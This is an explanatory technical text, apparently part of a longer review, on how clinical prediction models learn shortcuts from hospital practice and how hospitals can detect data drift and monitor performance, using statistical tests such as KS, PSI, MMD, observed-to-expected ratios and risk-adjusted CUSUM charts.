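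A model can predict well without test results. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, used 42.9 million American hospital stays and gave their model only demographics, admission details and the items charged on the first day. It had an AUROC of 0.89 for death in hospital, compared with 0.95 for a published model that used full records, including vital signs and laboratory results. The comparison is rough because the published model came from two other hospitals. It shows that doctors' actions contain much of the information needed to match the full-record model, but doesn't prove that the full-record model relied on those actions.

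### An alert that repeats the doctor's suspicion

An invented example shows why this matters for alerts. In a hospital where 5% of patients develop sepsis, vital signs on arrival are abnormal in 60% of those patients and 20% of the others. By the end of the first day, doctors have ordered a lactate test for 70% of the patients who will develop sepsis and 10% of the others. Assume that the two signs are independent within each group. A correct model trained on end-of-day records gives these risks:

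| Vital signs | Lactate ordered | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Yes | 53% |
| Normal | Yes | 16% |
| Abnormal | No | 5% |
| Normal | No | 0.9% |

The model's AUROC is 0.87, compared with 0.70 for a model that uses only vital signs. At a threshold of 10%, it also has higher sensitivity, specificity and net benefit. But it alerts on exactly the patients for whom a doctor has already ordered the test.

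If the hospital runs the larger model when patients arrive, before anyone has ordered tests, a patient with abnormal vital signs gets a risk of 5% and no alert. The true risk at that point is 14%, which the simpler model would give. If the hospital instead adds lactate to its routine admission tests, every patient gets a risk of at least 16% and sets off an alert. In both situations the larger model's AUROC falls to 0.70, so the lactate order no longer helps rank patients and only distorts their risks.

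The original Epic Sepsis Model seems to have predicted from hospital practice instead of illness, as the Michigan researchers suspected. Wong and colleagues note that it used antibiotics as a predictor. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) is the full report of the Michigan study of 77,000 inpatients. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When the researchers used only scores from before the first such order, the model's AUROC was 0.47, and it caught 20% of cases at the hospital's threshold.

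The AUROC of 0.47 may understate the model's performance. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score in the assessment period, and ending that period early for patients with sepsis gave them fewer chances to reach a high score. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, caution that cutting off predictions this way changes which patients and scores are compared, so the drop in AUROC doesn't directly measure how much the model depended on clinicians.

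The updated Epic sepsis model depends much less on clinicians' orders, though studies disagree about lactate. Wong and colleagues found that the AUROC fell by at most 0.02 at any of four health systems when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. Dutta and colleagues found that it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 in Boston with a lactate cut-off, but didn't fall when they used blood cultures or antibiotics instead. With the lactate cut-off, the AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38. Since AUPRC rises with prevalence, this cut-off probably left a group with more sepsis and fewer easy comparisons between patients with and without it, which could explain much of the lower AUROC.

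### Current models for tissue slides

Developers build many recent models for microscope slides by adapting *foundation models*, large networks that learn general features from many images. De Jong and colleagues (2025) tested ten of them in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. All ten strongly encoded which medical centre a slide came from, and the centre was easier to predict than the type of cancer. When classifiers built on these models mistook one cancer for another, the errors were traceable to similar-looking images of other cancers from the same centre.

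*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that, in a later evaluation of 20 models and 34 centres, robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and no model was fully robust. Averages can also hide weaknesses on individual images. In *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), biology did not outweigh features such as staining in some images, even for models in which it usually did.

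These results show that a shortcut is available, but not that a model uses it. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) makes this distinction for information such as race, which a network can encode without using it for a diagnosis. De Jong and colleagues' analysis of errors is better evidence of harm than the ability to predict the centre.

### Do the remedies work?

Removing a suspect input often leaves the same information elsewhere in the data. Yang and colleagues point out that leaving out test orders is not enough, because a worried clinician also measures vital signs more often. Filling in missing results doesn't erase the pattern of testing either. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* used a separate model to fill gaps in 39 laboratory measurements, but acknowledges that the prediction model could still partly detect what had been measured.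 On the chest X-rays, covering the metal tokens would have left dozens of other regions that identified the hospital.

Training on data from several hospitals helps only if the hospital doesn't predict the outcome. When prevalence was equal at both training sites, Zech and colleagues' model did about as well in Indiana as on images from its own hospitals. But a model trained on all the available images, with very unequal prevalence, had a higher AUROC in Indiana (0.815 versus 0.732). It had several times as many training images, which may have outweighed the harm from using the hospital as a shortcut. Balancing the sites by discarding most of the data can therefore make a model perform worse at a new hospital.

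Developers can also try to make a model ignore which centre its data came from. For tissue slides, *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that standardising the colours and then correcting the model's internal features for each centre didn't eliminate the loss of performance between centres. Removing everything that identifies a centre can also remove real signs of disease, because a cancer centre's slides may both differ in stain and contain more advanced tumours. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns that forcing a model to ignore such variables can remove a shortcut, useful information or both.

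*Causal selection* keeps only predictors whose relation to the outcome should stay the same when practice changes. A developer can choose them from a causal diagram, or compare hospitals and keep the predictors that have the same relation to the outcome in all of them. In the sepsis example, both approaches should keep vital signs, and the second would drop lactate orders if some of the hospitals test everyone. But comparing hospitals can't reveal the effect of a practice they all share. If every hospital sends pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, asthma will look protective in all of them. A causal diagram avoids this problem only if the person who draws it knows about the practice.

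External validation can also miss this problem. Zech and colleagues describe how a model for collapsed lungs might learn to detect the chest tubes used to treat them. The model could do well at many hospitals and still miss a collapsed lung in an emergency department patient who doesn't have a tube yet.

A stress test can directly check whether a model uses the shortcut. For images, researchers can alter only the suspected feature, such as a side marker, and see whether the prediction changes. For patient records, Yang and colleagues propose testing a model on predictions made before the first sign that clinicians suspected the condition, then repeating the test with other definitions of that sign. Using several definitions helps because a lactate order, for example, may be routine screening, and a written note may come hours after the first concern. Suspicions that nobody wrote down or acted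 on still won't appear in the records. These tests can show whether a model works when the hospital needs it, but they don't repair the model.

### When the signal is worth keeping

Agniel and colleagues object to treating the effects of hospital routine as noise. For 127 of the 210 tests with enough repeat measurements to analyse in pairs, a model with both the results and the timing was better than a model with only one of them. A blood count ordered at 4 a.m. reflects the doctor's examination and experience, which may not appear elsewhere in the record in a form a model can use. Removing that information makes predictions worse as long as practice stays the same.

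Whether to keep a pattern learned from hospital practice depends on what the prediction is for. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) calls the unedited pneumonia model a good one for health insurers, because they need to know what will happen to patients under the usual care. The model needs repair before it guides treatment. A hospital planning tomorrow's intensive care beds can use lactate orders, since it doesn't matter that the doctors are already worried, but a sepsis alert meant to warn those doctors has to work without the orders.

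Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest using information about doctors' actions separately from medical data such as scans. If the doctors' actions imply that a patient is at low risk but a model trained only on scans predicts a high risk, either the model is wrong or the doctors have missed something, and someone should review the case.

A model that uses signals of hospital practice also depends on the place and time in which it learned them. Agniel and colleagues say that a survival model built on their data might be useful only at the two Boston hospitals and would need updating as the hospitals' routines changed.

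## Can drift be detected before outcomes are known?

A hospital can often detect that its data have changed before it knows any outcomes, but this usually doesn't show whether the model's predictions have become worse. Inputs and predictions are available as soon as the model runs, but outcomes can take days or months. *Label-free monitoring* compares recent inputs or predictions with a reference sample, such as the training data or data from the model's first months of use.

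The simplest checks are of data quality. In the four systems that Kopanitsa followed, worsening calibration was more closely linked to missing and late inputs than to changes in demographics. If 10% of patients usually lack a lactate result, that share would rarely fall outside 8% to 12% by chance in a week with 1,000 patients. Software can also count impossible values, which would reveal a change of units at once, but subtler changes require statistical tests.

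### Comparing one predictor at a time

The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* (KS test) compares two samples of one continuous predictor. For every value $z$, it takes the share of patients at or below $z$ in each sample, written $F_{\text{ref}}(z)$ and $F_{\text{new}}(z)$. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

$$D=\max_z\left|F_{\text{ref}}(z)-F_{\text{new}}(z)\right|$$

With $n$ patients in each sample and no real change, $D$, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, exceeds about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$ in only 5% of comparisons. For 100 patients in each sample, this threshold is 0.19. If a new assay raises a normally distributed blood test by one standard deviation, the gap is about 0.38, so the hospital would notice quickly.

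The KS test is poor at detecting large errors that affect a small share of patients. If 2% of creatinine values arrive in the wrong unit, the true gap between the two cumulative distributions can't exceed 0.02, and each sample would need about 9,200 patients for that gap to reach the test's threshold.

The *population stability index* (PSI), which banks use widely, measures the size of a change. The analyst divides the predictor into bins and compares the share of patients in each bin now, $p_i$, with the share in the reference sample, $q_i$:

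$$\text{PSI}=\sum_i (p_i-q_i)\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

*Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, gives the usual rule of thumb. A value below 0.1 means a very slight change, 0.1 to 0.2 a minor one, and above 0.2 a significant one.

These limits have no connection to medical risk. In the invented sepsis example, the share of patients with a fever rose from 24% to 28%, which gives a PSI of only 0.008. The actual risk of sepsis for a patient with a fever could have changed a great deal or not at all, depending on why the share rose. The PSI also becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one sample, so software has to merge bins or add a small number to each. The Jensen-Shannon distance avoids this problem by comparing each sample with the average of the two, and it always lies between 0 and 1 with base-2 logarithms.

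### A change that both tests miss

Neither test can detect a change in how predictors vary together. In the earlier model B, the log-odds are $\alpha+2x_1-x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standardised blood tests with a correlation $r$ of 0.95. Suppose a software fault starts filing the $x_2$ results under the wrong patients. The correlation falls to 0, but the same results still enter the database, so the distribution of each blood test is unchanged and its KS statistic and PSI stay near zero.

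The model's predictions change a great deal. The variance of the log-odds is

$$\text{Var}(2x_1-x_2)=4+1-4r=5-4r$$

The standard deviation therefore rises from $\sqrt{1.2}=1.1$ to $\sqrt{5}=2.2$. If the true risk depends only on $x_1$, the calibration slope falls from 0.88 to 0.40, as calculated earlier.

In their paper on *dashi*, a software library for analysing shifts in health data, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) warn that standard checks of single variables can miss changes in joint distributions. A hospital could also monitor the correlation between every pair of predictors, but for a model with 97 predictors, such as eCARTv5, that would mean tracking 4,656 pairs.

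### Comparing all the predictors at once

One way to compare whole patient records is to train a second model to tell old patients from new ones. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe five steps:

1. Take equal numbers of reference and new patients, and label them 0 and 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier to predict the label.
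4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Compare that accuracy with chance. If nothing has changed, it is approximately normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation $1/(2\sqrt{n_{\text{test}}})$.

With 1,000 test patients, an accuracy above 52.6% is significant at the 5% level. In the blood-test example, a simple rule that calls a patient new if the two results differ by more than 0.56 standard deviations would be right about 81% of the time.

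However, the test can only find differences that the chosen classifier can represent. Logistic regression on $x_1$ and $x_2$ would do no better than chance here, because the average of each test is unchanged. A more flexible classifier could find the rule but needs more patients for training, which leaves fewer for testing. High accuracy can also come from a trivial difference. Zech and colleagues in effect ran a test of this kind when they used a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. The network was almost perfectly accurate, and it could succeed using parts of the image unrelated to pneumonia.

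*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) doesn't require a classifier. It measures how similar patients are within each sample and between the two samples. *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) defines it as the largest difference in average value that any function in a chosen class can show between the two populations. In practice, one chooses a similarity function $k$, such as $k(x,x')=e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/2}$, which is 1 for identical patients and approaches 0 for very different ones. Then

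$$\text{MMD}^2=\text{mean}\,k(\text{ref},\text{ref})+\text{mean}\,k(\text{new},\text{new})-2\,\text{mean}\,k(\text{ref},\text{new})$$

If the two populations are the same, all three averages are equal and the result is 0. In the blood-test example, the expected similarity is 0.43 between two old patients, 0.33 between two new ones and 0.35 between an old and a new one, so the squared MMD is 0.43 + 0.33 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.06. To judge whether a difference could be due to chance, the analyst repeatedly shuffles the patients between the two samples and recalculates the squared MMD.

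MMD has no natural unit and doesn't show which predictor changed. It can also miss a large change in one predictor among many. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) gradually increased the recorded ages in a census dataset with 14 predictors by up to 20 years. With 200 records a day, the KS test raised an alarm on 90% of the affected days, a classifier test on 46%, and MMD with its default settings on none.

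### Monitoring the model's predictions

A hospital can also apply these tests to the model's outputs. This reduces many predictors to one number per patient and gives the most weight to the predictors the model relies on. In the blood-test example, the largest gap between the old and new distributions of log-odds is 0.17. The KS threshold for 200 patients in each sample is 0.14, so a fairly small sample would usually reveal a change that the separate tests missed.

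Drift checks need to compare whole distributions, because opposite changes can cancel out in the average. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem in credit scoring, where one characteristic may shift applicants towards lower risk while another shifts them towards higher risk.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several ways of detecting artificial changes in two sets of images, handwritten digits and everyday objects. Testing the outputs of an existing classifier worked best overall. It detected 47% of the changes with 100 new images and 79% with 10,000, compared with 21% and 67% for a classifier trained to separate old images from new. But the existing classifier gave ten probabilities for each image, one per class. A sepsis model gives only one, so changes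 could more easily go unnoticed.

The table compares the methods on five changes to the blood-test example. It assumes large samples, a flexible classifier and a true risk that depends only on $x_1$.

| Change | Each predictor separately | Both predictors together | Outputs of model B | Do the predictions get worse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new assay raises $x_2$ by 1 standard deviation | Detected | Detected | Detected | Yes |
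| The $x_2$ results go to the wrong patients | Missed | Detected | Detected | Yes |
| A new analyser raises $x_1$ readings by 0.5 and $x_2$ readings by 1 | Detected | Detected | Missed | No |
| Sicker patients arrive, with both tests 0.5 higher | Detected | Detected | Detected | Hardly |
| Better treatment halves every patient's risk | Missed | Missed | Missed | Yes |

In the third row, the two errors cancel because 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0. In the last row, the predictors and predictions stay the same, so only outcomes can reveal the problem. Monitoring the inputs to EuroSCORE, the heart-surgery model, would have been misleading because patients became sicker while actual mortality fell.

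Evidence from medical images also favours using more than one method. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues found that tests on the model's outputs were best at detecting changes in prevalence, while tests on general image features were best at detecting changes in scanners or in the share of women. With 1,000 chest X-rays, the feature test detected 65% of prevalence shifts and all of the shifts in scanners or the share of women. The two tests combined detected nearly all the shifts.

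The same team tried to identify the kind of shift without labels. Their method estimates the new prevalence, resamples the reference images to match it, and compares the image features again. If the difference disappears, the method attributes the change to prevalence alone. With 500 images, it correctly identified 91% of prevalence shifts on average. Images contain far more information than the single symptom in the fever example, so there are more ways to rule out a change in prevalence. But the team created the shifts by choosing which images to include. The method also has no category for concept shift, so it could miss a change in the risk itself or misclassify it as another kind of shift.

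### Monitoring seven hospitals in Toronto

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested label-free monitoring on records from 143,049 patients in general medicine wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. Each day, their neural network predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks, using 91 predictors including laboratory results, transfusions, imaging reports and administrative data.

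The team first tried several detection methods on artificial changes to the data, such as added noise. They got the best results by running patients' data through the model and then using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to compare its outputs with those for reference patients. They used this method both to compare fixed groups of patients and to follow a moving 14-day window.

| Change | Detected? |
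|---|---|
| Patients under 65 | Yes, and more strongly in younger groups |
| Men compared with women | No |
| Admission from a nursing home or an acute care institution | Yes |
| Model moved from community to academic hospitals | Yes |
| Model moved from academic to community hospitals | No |
| Number of BNP tests (a marker of heart failure) at one hospital | Yes |
| Number of D-dimer tests (a marker of blood clots) at one hospital | Yes |
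| Upgrade to high-sensitivity troponin tests at two hospitals | No |
| Covid-19 pandemic as a whole | No |
| April 2020, during the first wave | Yes |

The results probably differ between the two directions of transfer because the method compares model outputs, and each direction uses a model trained at a different hospital. Although the difference between academic and community patients is the same in both directions, a model trained on community patients may give academic patients unusual scores even if a model trained on academic patients doesn't give community patients unusual scores.

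The missed troponin upgrade is harder to interpret. Such an upgrade can change what a positive result means, but it would have been harmless if the model gave troponin little weight. Alternatively, the relation between troponin and death could have changed without much effect on the distribution of predictions, and the monitor would not detect that. The pandemic result is easier to explain, because averaging over a long period can hide a disturbance that lasted a month.

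The detected shifts lowered AUROC, AUPRC or both in the population as a whole, but some groups of patients lost much more:

| Shift | Patients | Change in AUROC | Change in AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNP testing | Nervous system diseases | −0.26 | −0.21 |
| BNP testing | Mental and neurodevelopmental disorders | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| D-dimer testing | Digestive diseases | −0.16 | −0.21 |
| D-dimer testing | Cancers and other tumours | −0.11 | −0.22 |
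| D-dimer testing | Circulatory diseases | −0.09 | −0.22 |
| Community to academic hospitals | Aged 65 or over | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Community to academic hospitals | Younger patients | +0.07 | −0.26 |

The changes in BNP and D-dimer testing also affected predictions for patients with respiratory disease, for whom the AUROC fell by 0.12. These losses are large enough to matter, but their exact size is uncertain. The published standard errors measure only the variation across five training runs with different random starting weights, so they leave out the uncertainty from small patient groups. Some shifts also coincided with a change in the share of patients who died, which could have changed the AUPRC even if the model ranked patients equally well.

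The study simulated monitoring on past records and filled some missing values with a patient's later results, which a live system wouldn't have yet. It also gave deaths extra weight during training but reported no calibration measures, so it can't show whether the alarms came before the predicted risks became inaccurate. Subasri and colleagues then used the alarms to decide when to update the model.

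Label-free monitoring may save less time here than it seems to, because a 14-day window takes two weeks to fill with patients from after a change, and the hospital would know each patient's outcome after two weeks anyway, apart from reporting delays. A large change may be detectable before the window fills, but label-free monitoring saves time most clearly when outcomes take months.

### Covid-19 in chest X-rays

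*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital system in Mississauga, near Toronto. The researchers monitored the AUROC of a model that looked for 14 kinds of finding, and ran MMD tests on image features, on the model's outputs and on both together.

The combined test detected the arrival of covid-19 and the end of the first wave, each with a delay, while the average AUROC hardly changed. Kore and colleagues conclude that performance is a poor indicator of drift. That is true, but hospitals usually care about drift because it may harm performance, and there was little sign of harm here. Calibration could still have worsened while AUROC stayed stable. A change in how radiologists wrote their reports could also have affected the measured performance,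 because software extracted the labels from those reports.

Detecting even a harmless shift can be useful. Kore and colleagues give the example of a hospital that checks its model each month on 90 men and 10 women, to match its patients. If women later become the majority of patients and the model is less accurate for them, the monthly results will look as good as before while real performance gets worse. An input monitor would show that the hospital needs to change its sample.

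Sample size had a large effect on detection. In one experiment, the team replaced up to half of the new images with images from men. With 500 images in each sample, the p-value never fell below 0.1, but with 4,000 it fell below 0.05 once they had replaced 40% of the images. A large radiology department may collect 4,000 X-rays in days, but a small one could need months.

Increases in some patient groups were also easier to detect than in others. Replacing 5% of the images with ones from patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, while it took 30% for patients over 65. Part of the reason may be that young patients were only 6% of the population, so replacing 5% of the images nearly doubled their share to 11%, while replacing 30% raised the share of patients over 65 from 62% to 73%. Rarity doesn't explain everything, because an increase in inpatients, the most common type of patient,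 was easier to detect than an increase in outpatients.

### Why a detected shift may be harmless

Statistical tests check whether two samples come from different populations. Harm depends on whether the model's errors have increased, and either can happen without the other. Rabanser and colleagues found a shift between the official training and test images in a set of handwritten digits. The sixes leaned slightly differently, which had no worrying effect on the classifier.

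*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) tests the difference directly, using two public neural networks for chest X-rays. Each network turns an image into 1,024 numbers, called its representation, and its last layer calculates weighted sums of these to produce the outputs. The 1,024 numbers can change in many ways without changing any of the sums, just as raising $x_1$ by 0.5 and $x_2$ by 1 leaves model B's log-odds unchanged.

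The researchers made three such changes of different sizes in each of the two networks. No output changed by more than a rounding error. A monitor that compared representations raised an alarm for all six changes, while one that compared outputs raised none. Both results were accurate, but a hospital that took every representation alarm to mean the model was failing would have been wrong six times.

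They then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as adding noise, blurring or changing the brightness. The representation monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. In a typical case, about 87% of the change in the representation (measured by its squared size) was in directions that had no effect on the last layer's output. Some of the alterations improved a measure of calibration.

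Which monitor better predicted harm depended on how harm was measured. The change in the average output probability predicted how much the Brier score would worsen with a typical error of 0.007, compared with 0.015 for guessing the average harm. This accuracy is less surprising given that the Brier score is calculated from the same probabilities. The representation monitor was no better than guessing the average. For losses of AUROC, the representation monitor was more accurate than the average probability, which did worse than guessing.

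Both networks had AUROCs below the study's minimum of 0.75. To test whether the findings depended on network design, Badea and colleagues repeated the experiment with two networks of other designs, which had AUROCs of about 0.77. The representation monitor again raised six alarms and the output monitor none. Because the image changes were artificial, the 97% and 52% do not estimate how often alarms would sound in a hospital. The six harmless changes are stronger evidence, since even one is enough to show that a detectable shift need not affect the predictions.

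### False alarms from repeated testing

Testing many predictors for drift produces false alarms. If nothing has changed, a hospital that runs 100 independent tests at the 5% level should expect five false alarms and has a 99.4% chance of at least one. If it repeats the tests every day with new patients, it can expect about 1,800 a year. When predictors are correlated, the average number is the same, but the alarms tend to come in clusters, which can make them look more like real drift.

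The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 100 tests, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.0005 instead of 0.05, and the chance of any false alarm that day is at most 5%. The correction also makes the tests less sensitive. The KS threshold rises by half, so detecting a change of a given size takes about 2.25 times as many patients. Repeating the corrected tests daily could still produce a false alarm on about 18 days a year.

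Singh measured false alarms by drawing daily batches from an unchanged set of census records for 30 simulated days. The table gives the average number of days with an alarm.

| Records per day | PSI above 0.2 | KS test | Classifier test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 500 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

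The PSI does badly in small batches because random variation alone makes it positive. With $B$ bins, $n$ new records and $m$ reference records, its average value when nothing has changed is roughly

$$(B-1)\left(\frac1n+\frac1m\right)$$

Singh used ten bins and a large reference sample, so 50 records give an average of about 9/50 = 0.18 for each predictor, just below the standard alarm limit of 0.2. With 14 predictors, at least one will almost always exceed the limit, so a small hospital that uses it could get an alarm every day.

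Singh also reports that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed results for the KS test and MMD are identical with and without it. If the uncorrected version had run 14 independent tests at the 5% level, it would have raised an alarm on about 15 of the 30 days. The software may have used a stricter threshold in both versions, so the study is poor evidence of the correction's effect.

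Large samples cause the opposite problem. With 100,000 patients in each sample, the KS test gives a significant result for a gap of only 0.6 percentage points, which is rarely important. A hospital therefore needs to set a minimum size of change for raising an alert, as well as a p-value threshold. It should also not count each score as a separate patient, because a system like eCARTv5 scores each patient many times, which would make the sample look much larger than it is.

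Hospitals that share a model must also choose whether to pool their data when monitoring for drift. Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, simulated drift in a model's outputs at four sites. Monitoring the pooled data detected 55% of the affected batches, while giving each site its own monitor and reference sample detected 86%. But only 75% of the separate monitors' alarms were correct, compared with 91% of the pooled monitor's. Two of the sites had 11 and 14 reference patients, so the figures are rough.

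A hospital can estimate a monitor's false-alarm rate by running it on past periods without known changes. Badea and colleagues did this with unaltered images and got one or two alarms in 30 runs, about what a test at the 5% significance level should produce. The hospital should include different seasons in those periods, because otherwise it may get an alarm every winter.

### Estimating performance without outcomes

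Some software goes further and estimates the model's current performance from its own predictions. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, use one such method, *confidence-based performance estimation*, as part of a monitoring system. If the predicted risks $p_i$ are correct, their sum is the expected number of events. At an alert threshold $t$, this gives

$$\text{estimated PPV}=\frac{\sum_{p_i\ge t}p_i}{\text{number of alerts}},\qquad \text{estimated sensitivity}=\frac{\sum_{p_i\ge t}p_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

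In the original invented hospital, 200 patients had a predicted risk of 20%, and the predicted risks of all 10,000 patients added up to 100. A 10% threshold flags those 200 patients, whose predicted risks add up to 40. The estimated positive predictive value is therefore 40/200 = 20%, and the estimated sensitivity is 40/100 = 40%. Both estimates are exactly right because the model was perfectly calibrated.

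The method needs well-calibrated probabilities and a large enough sample, as Zafar and colleagues point out. It works under covariate shift if the model is still calibrated for the new mix of patients. But because it assumes calibration, it can't check it, and that is what a hospital most needs to check. For example, if better care halves everyone's risk, the estimated positive predictive value stays at 20% when the real one has fallen to 10%.

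The estimated AUROC can rise when the model gets worse. When a filing error assigns the $x_2$ results to the wrong patients, model B's predictions spread out, which looks like greater confidence. If the outcome is rare and the log-odds have standard deviation $s$, a calibrated model has an AUROC of $\Phi(s/\sqrt2)$, so the wider spread raises the estimate from 0.78 to 0.94, while the real AUROC falls from 0.75 to 0.74.

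Another approach is to train a second model to predict the first one's errors, using earlier patients whose outcomes are known. Badea and colleagues tried this, but their error models explained only 6% and 8% of the variation in errors between images. They consider these models too weak to test the approach fairly. Even a better error model would be reliable only if the errors still followed the same pattern after the data changed.

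A small number of new labels can provide a more direct check. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the cases that a classifier most confidently identifies as new, then testing the original model on them. In their experiments, this required labels for 0.1% to 1% of the images. Because the selected cases are the most unusual ones, the model may perform worse on them than it does overall. The method also suits diagnosis better than prognosis, because a radiologist can label 50 unusual X-rays in an afternoon, while predictions of 30-day mortality can't be fully checked until 30 days have passed.

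## How is performance monitored once outcomes arrive?

Once outcomes arrive, a hospital can compare them with the predicted risks. This takes a long time when events are rare. The comparison can also be misleading when staff treat the patients the model flags, because successful treatment prevents the events the model predicted.

### Observed and expected events

The simplest check divides the number of events that occurred by the number the model predicted:

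$$\frac{O}{E}=\frac{\sum y_i}{\sum p_i}$$

The ideal ratio of observed to expected outcomes is 1. For EuroSCORE, the heart-surgery model, the ratio had fallen to about 0.37 after ten years in Britain and Ireland, too low to be due to chance. Smaller errors are harder to distinguish from chance. If the model is correct and the outcome is rare, the observed count has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{E}$, where $E$ is the expected count, so 95% of ratios lie within $1.96/\sqrt{E}$ of 1.

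| Expected events | Chance variation in the ratio | Patients needed at 1% prevalence | Patients needed at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±39% | 2,500 | 250 |
| 100 | ±20% | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 400 | ±10% | 40,000 | 4,000 |

A rolling check recalculates this ratio, and usually the calibration intercept and slope, for a moving window of the latest patients. If prevalence is 1% and better care suddenly halves everyone's risk, the average ratio in a window of 2,500 patients falls below the range expected by chance after about 1,950 new patients. With a window of 10,000, this takes about 3,900 new patients, because earlier patients stay in the window longer. If risk falls by only a quarter, the average ratio never leaves that range in the shorter window, but it does in the longer one after about 7,800 new patients.

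*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a study of patients hospitalised with covid-19, describes the same trade-off and uses a window of 2,000 patients for its updates. A hospital concerned about both sudden and gradual changes could run two windows, but this would produce more false alarms.

### The risk-adjusted CUSUM chart

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart avoids choosing a window by adding up evidence patient by patient. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, designed a version for heart surgeons that allows for how ill each patient was. It tests whether the odds of death are still those the model predicts or have become $R$ times as high. Each patient gets a score $W_t$, and the chart $X_t$ starts at 0:

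$$W_t=y_t\ln R-\ln(1-p_t+Rp_t),\qquad X_t=\max(0,\;X_{t-1}+W_t)$$

Here are five invented patients on a chart that looks for a doubling of the odds ($R=2$):

| Predicted risk | Event? | Score | Chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | −0.18 | 0 |
| 1% | Yes | +0.68 | 0.68 |
| 7.5% | No | −0.07 | 0.61 |
| 20% | Yes | +0.51 | 1.12 |
| 20% | No | −0.18 | 0.94 |

The first patient would have taken the chart below zero, so it stays at zero. This rule stops a long run of good results from hiding a later deterioration. An unexpected event raises the chart more than an expected one.

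The chart signals when it reaches a control limit. Steiner and colleagues used a limit of 4.5 to detect a doubling of the odds, with a second chart to detect a halving. At a centre with about 1,000 operations a year, each chart would give a false alarm about once every nine years, so a centre using both should expect false alarms about twice as often. The second chart matters most for prediction models because they more often come to overestimate risk than underestimate it.

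In the invented hospital with 100 events per 10,000 patients, a doubling of the odds would take the first chart to 4.5 after roughly 1,500 patients, about 27 of whom would have the event. *Debate*, a comparison of methods for monitoring surgeons, also shows that detection is slow for rare outcomes. When mortality was 2% instead of the expected 1%, only 32% of the simulated CUSUM charts were above the limit at the 200th patient. In another scenario, six patients in a row died just before the 100th patient. At that point, every CUSUM chart was above its limit, compared with 32% of charts that plotted the running difference between expected and observed deaths.

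That running difference is easier for staff to read because it is measured in patients. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* therefore plots the difference and uses the CUSUM to decide when to signal.

The CUSUM chart can miss a poor calibration slope in a prediction model. Every event adds the same $\ln R$, whichever patient has it, so the chart's average movement depends on how many events occur and not on which patients have them. The heart-attack model that Riley and colleagues tested would probably pass, because it predicted the total number of deaths almost exactly even though its calibration slope was 0.72. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) describes the complementary test, developed for credit. It takes the number of events each month as given and checks only whether they happened to the people with the higher predicted risks, so it tests the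 slope alone.

A signal doesn't identify its cause either. Steiner and colleagues used the chart to look for problems with care, but they warn that the risk model may have missed something that made the patients sicker, so an independent clinician should review the deaths behind each signal. When a hospital uses the chart to monitor its model instead, a change in care can also set it off. Steiner and colleagues add that surgeons can exaggerate how ill their patients are, knowingly or not, and so always appear to do better than predicted. On a chart used to monitor a model, this would look as if the model were overestimating risk.

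### Why repeated looks need their own tests

A hospital that tests calibration on each month's patients at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Testing all the accumulated data each month gives fewer false alarms at first, but the total still grows with each test. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) explains that looking early invalidates an ordinary p-value, which assumes a sample size fixed in advance.

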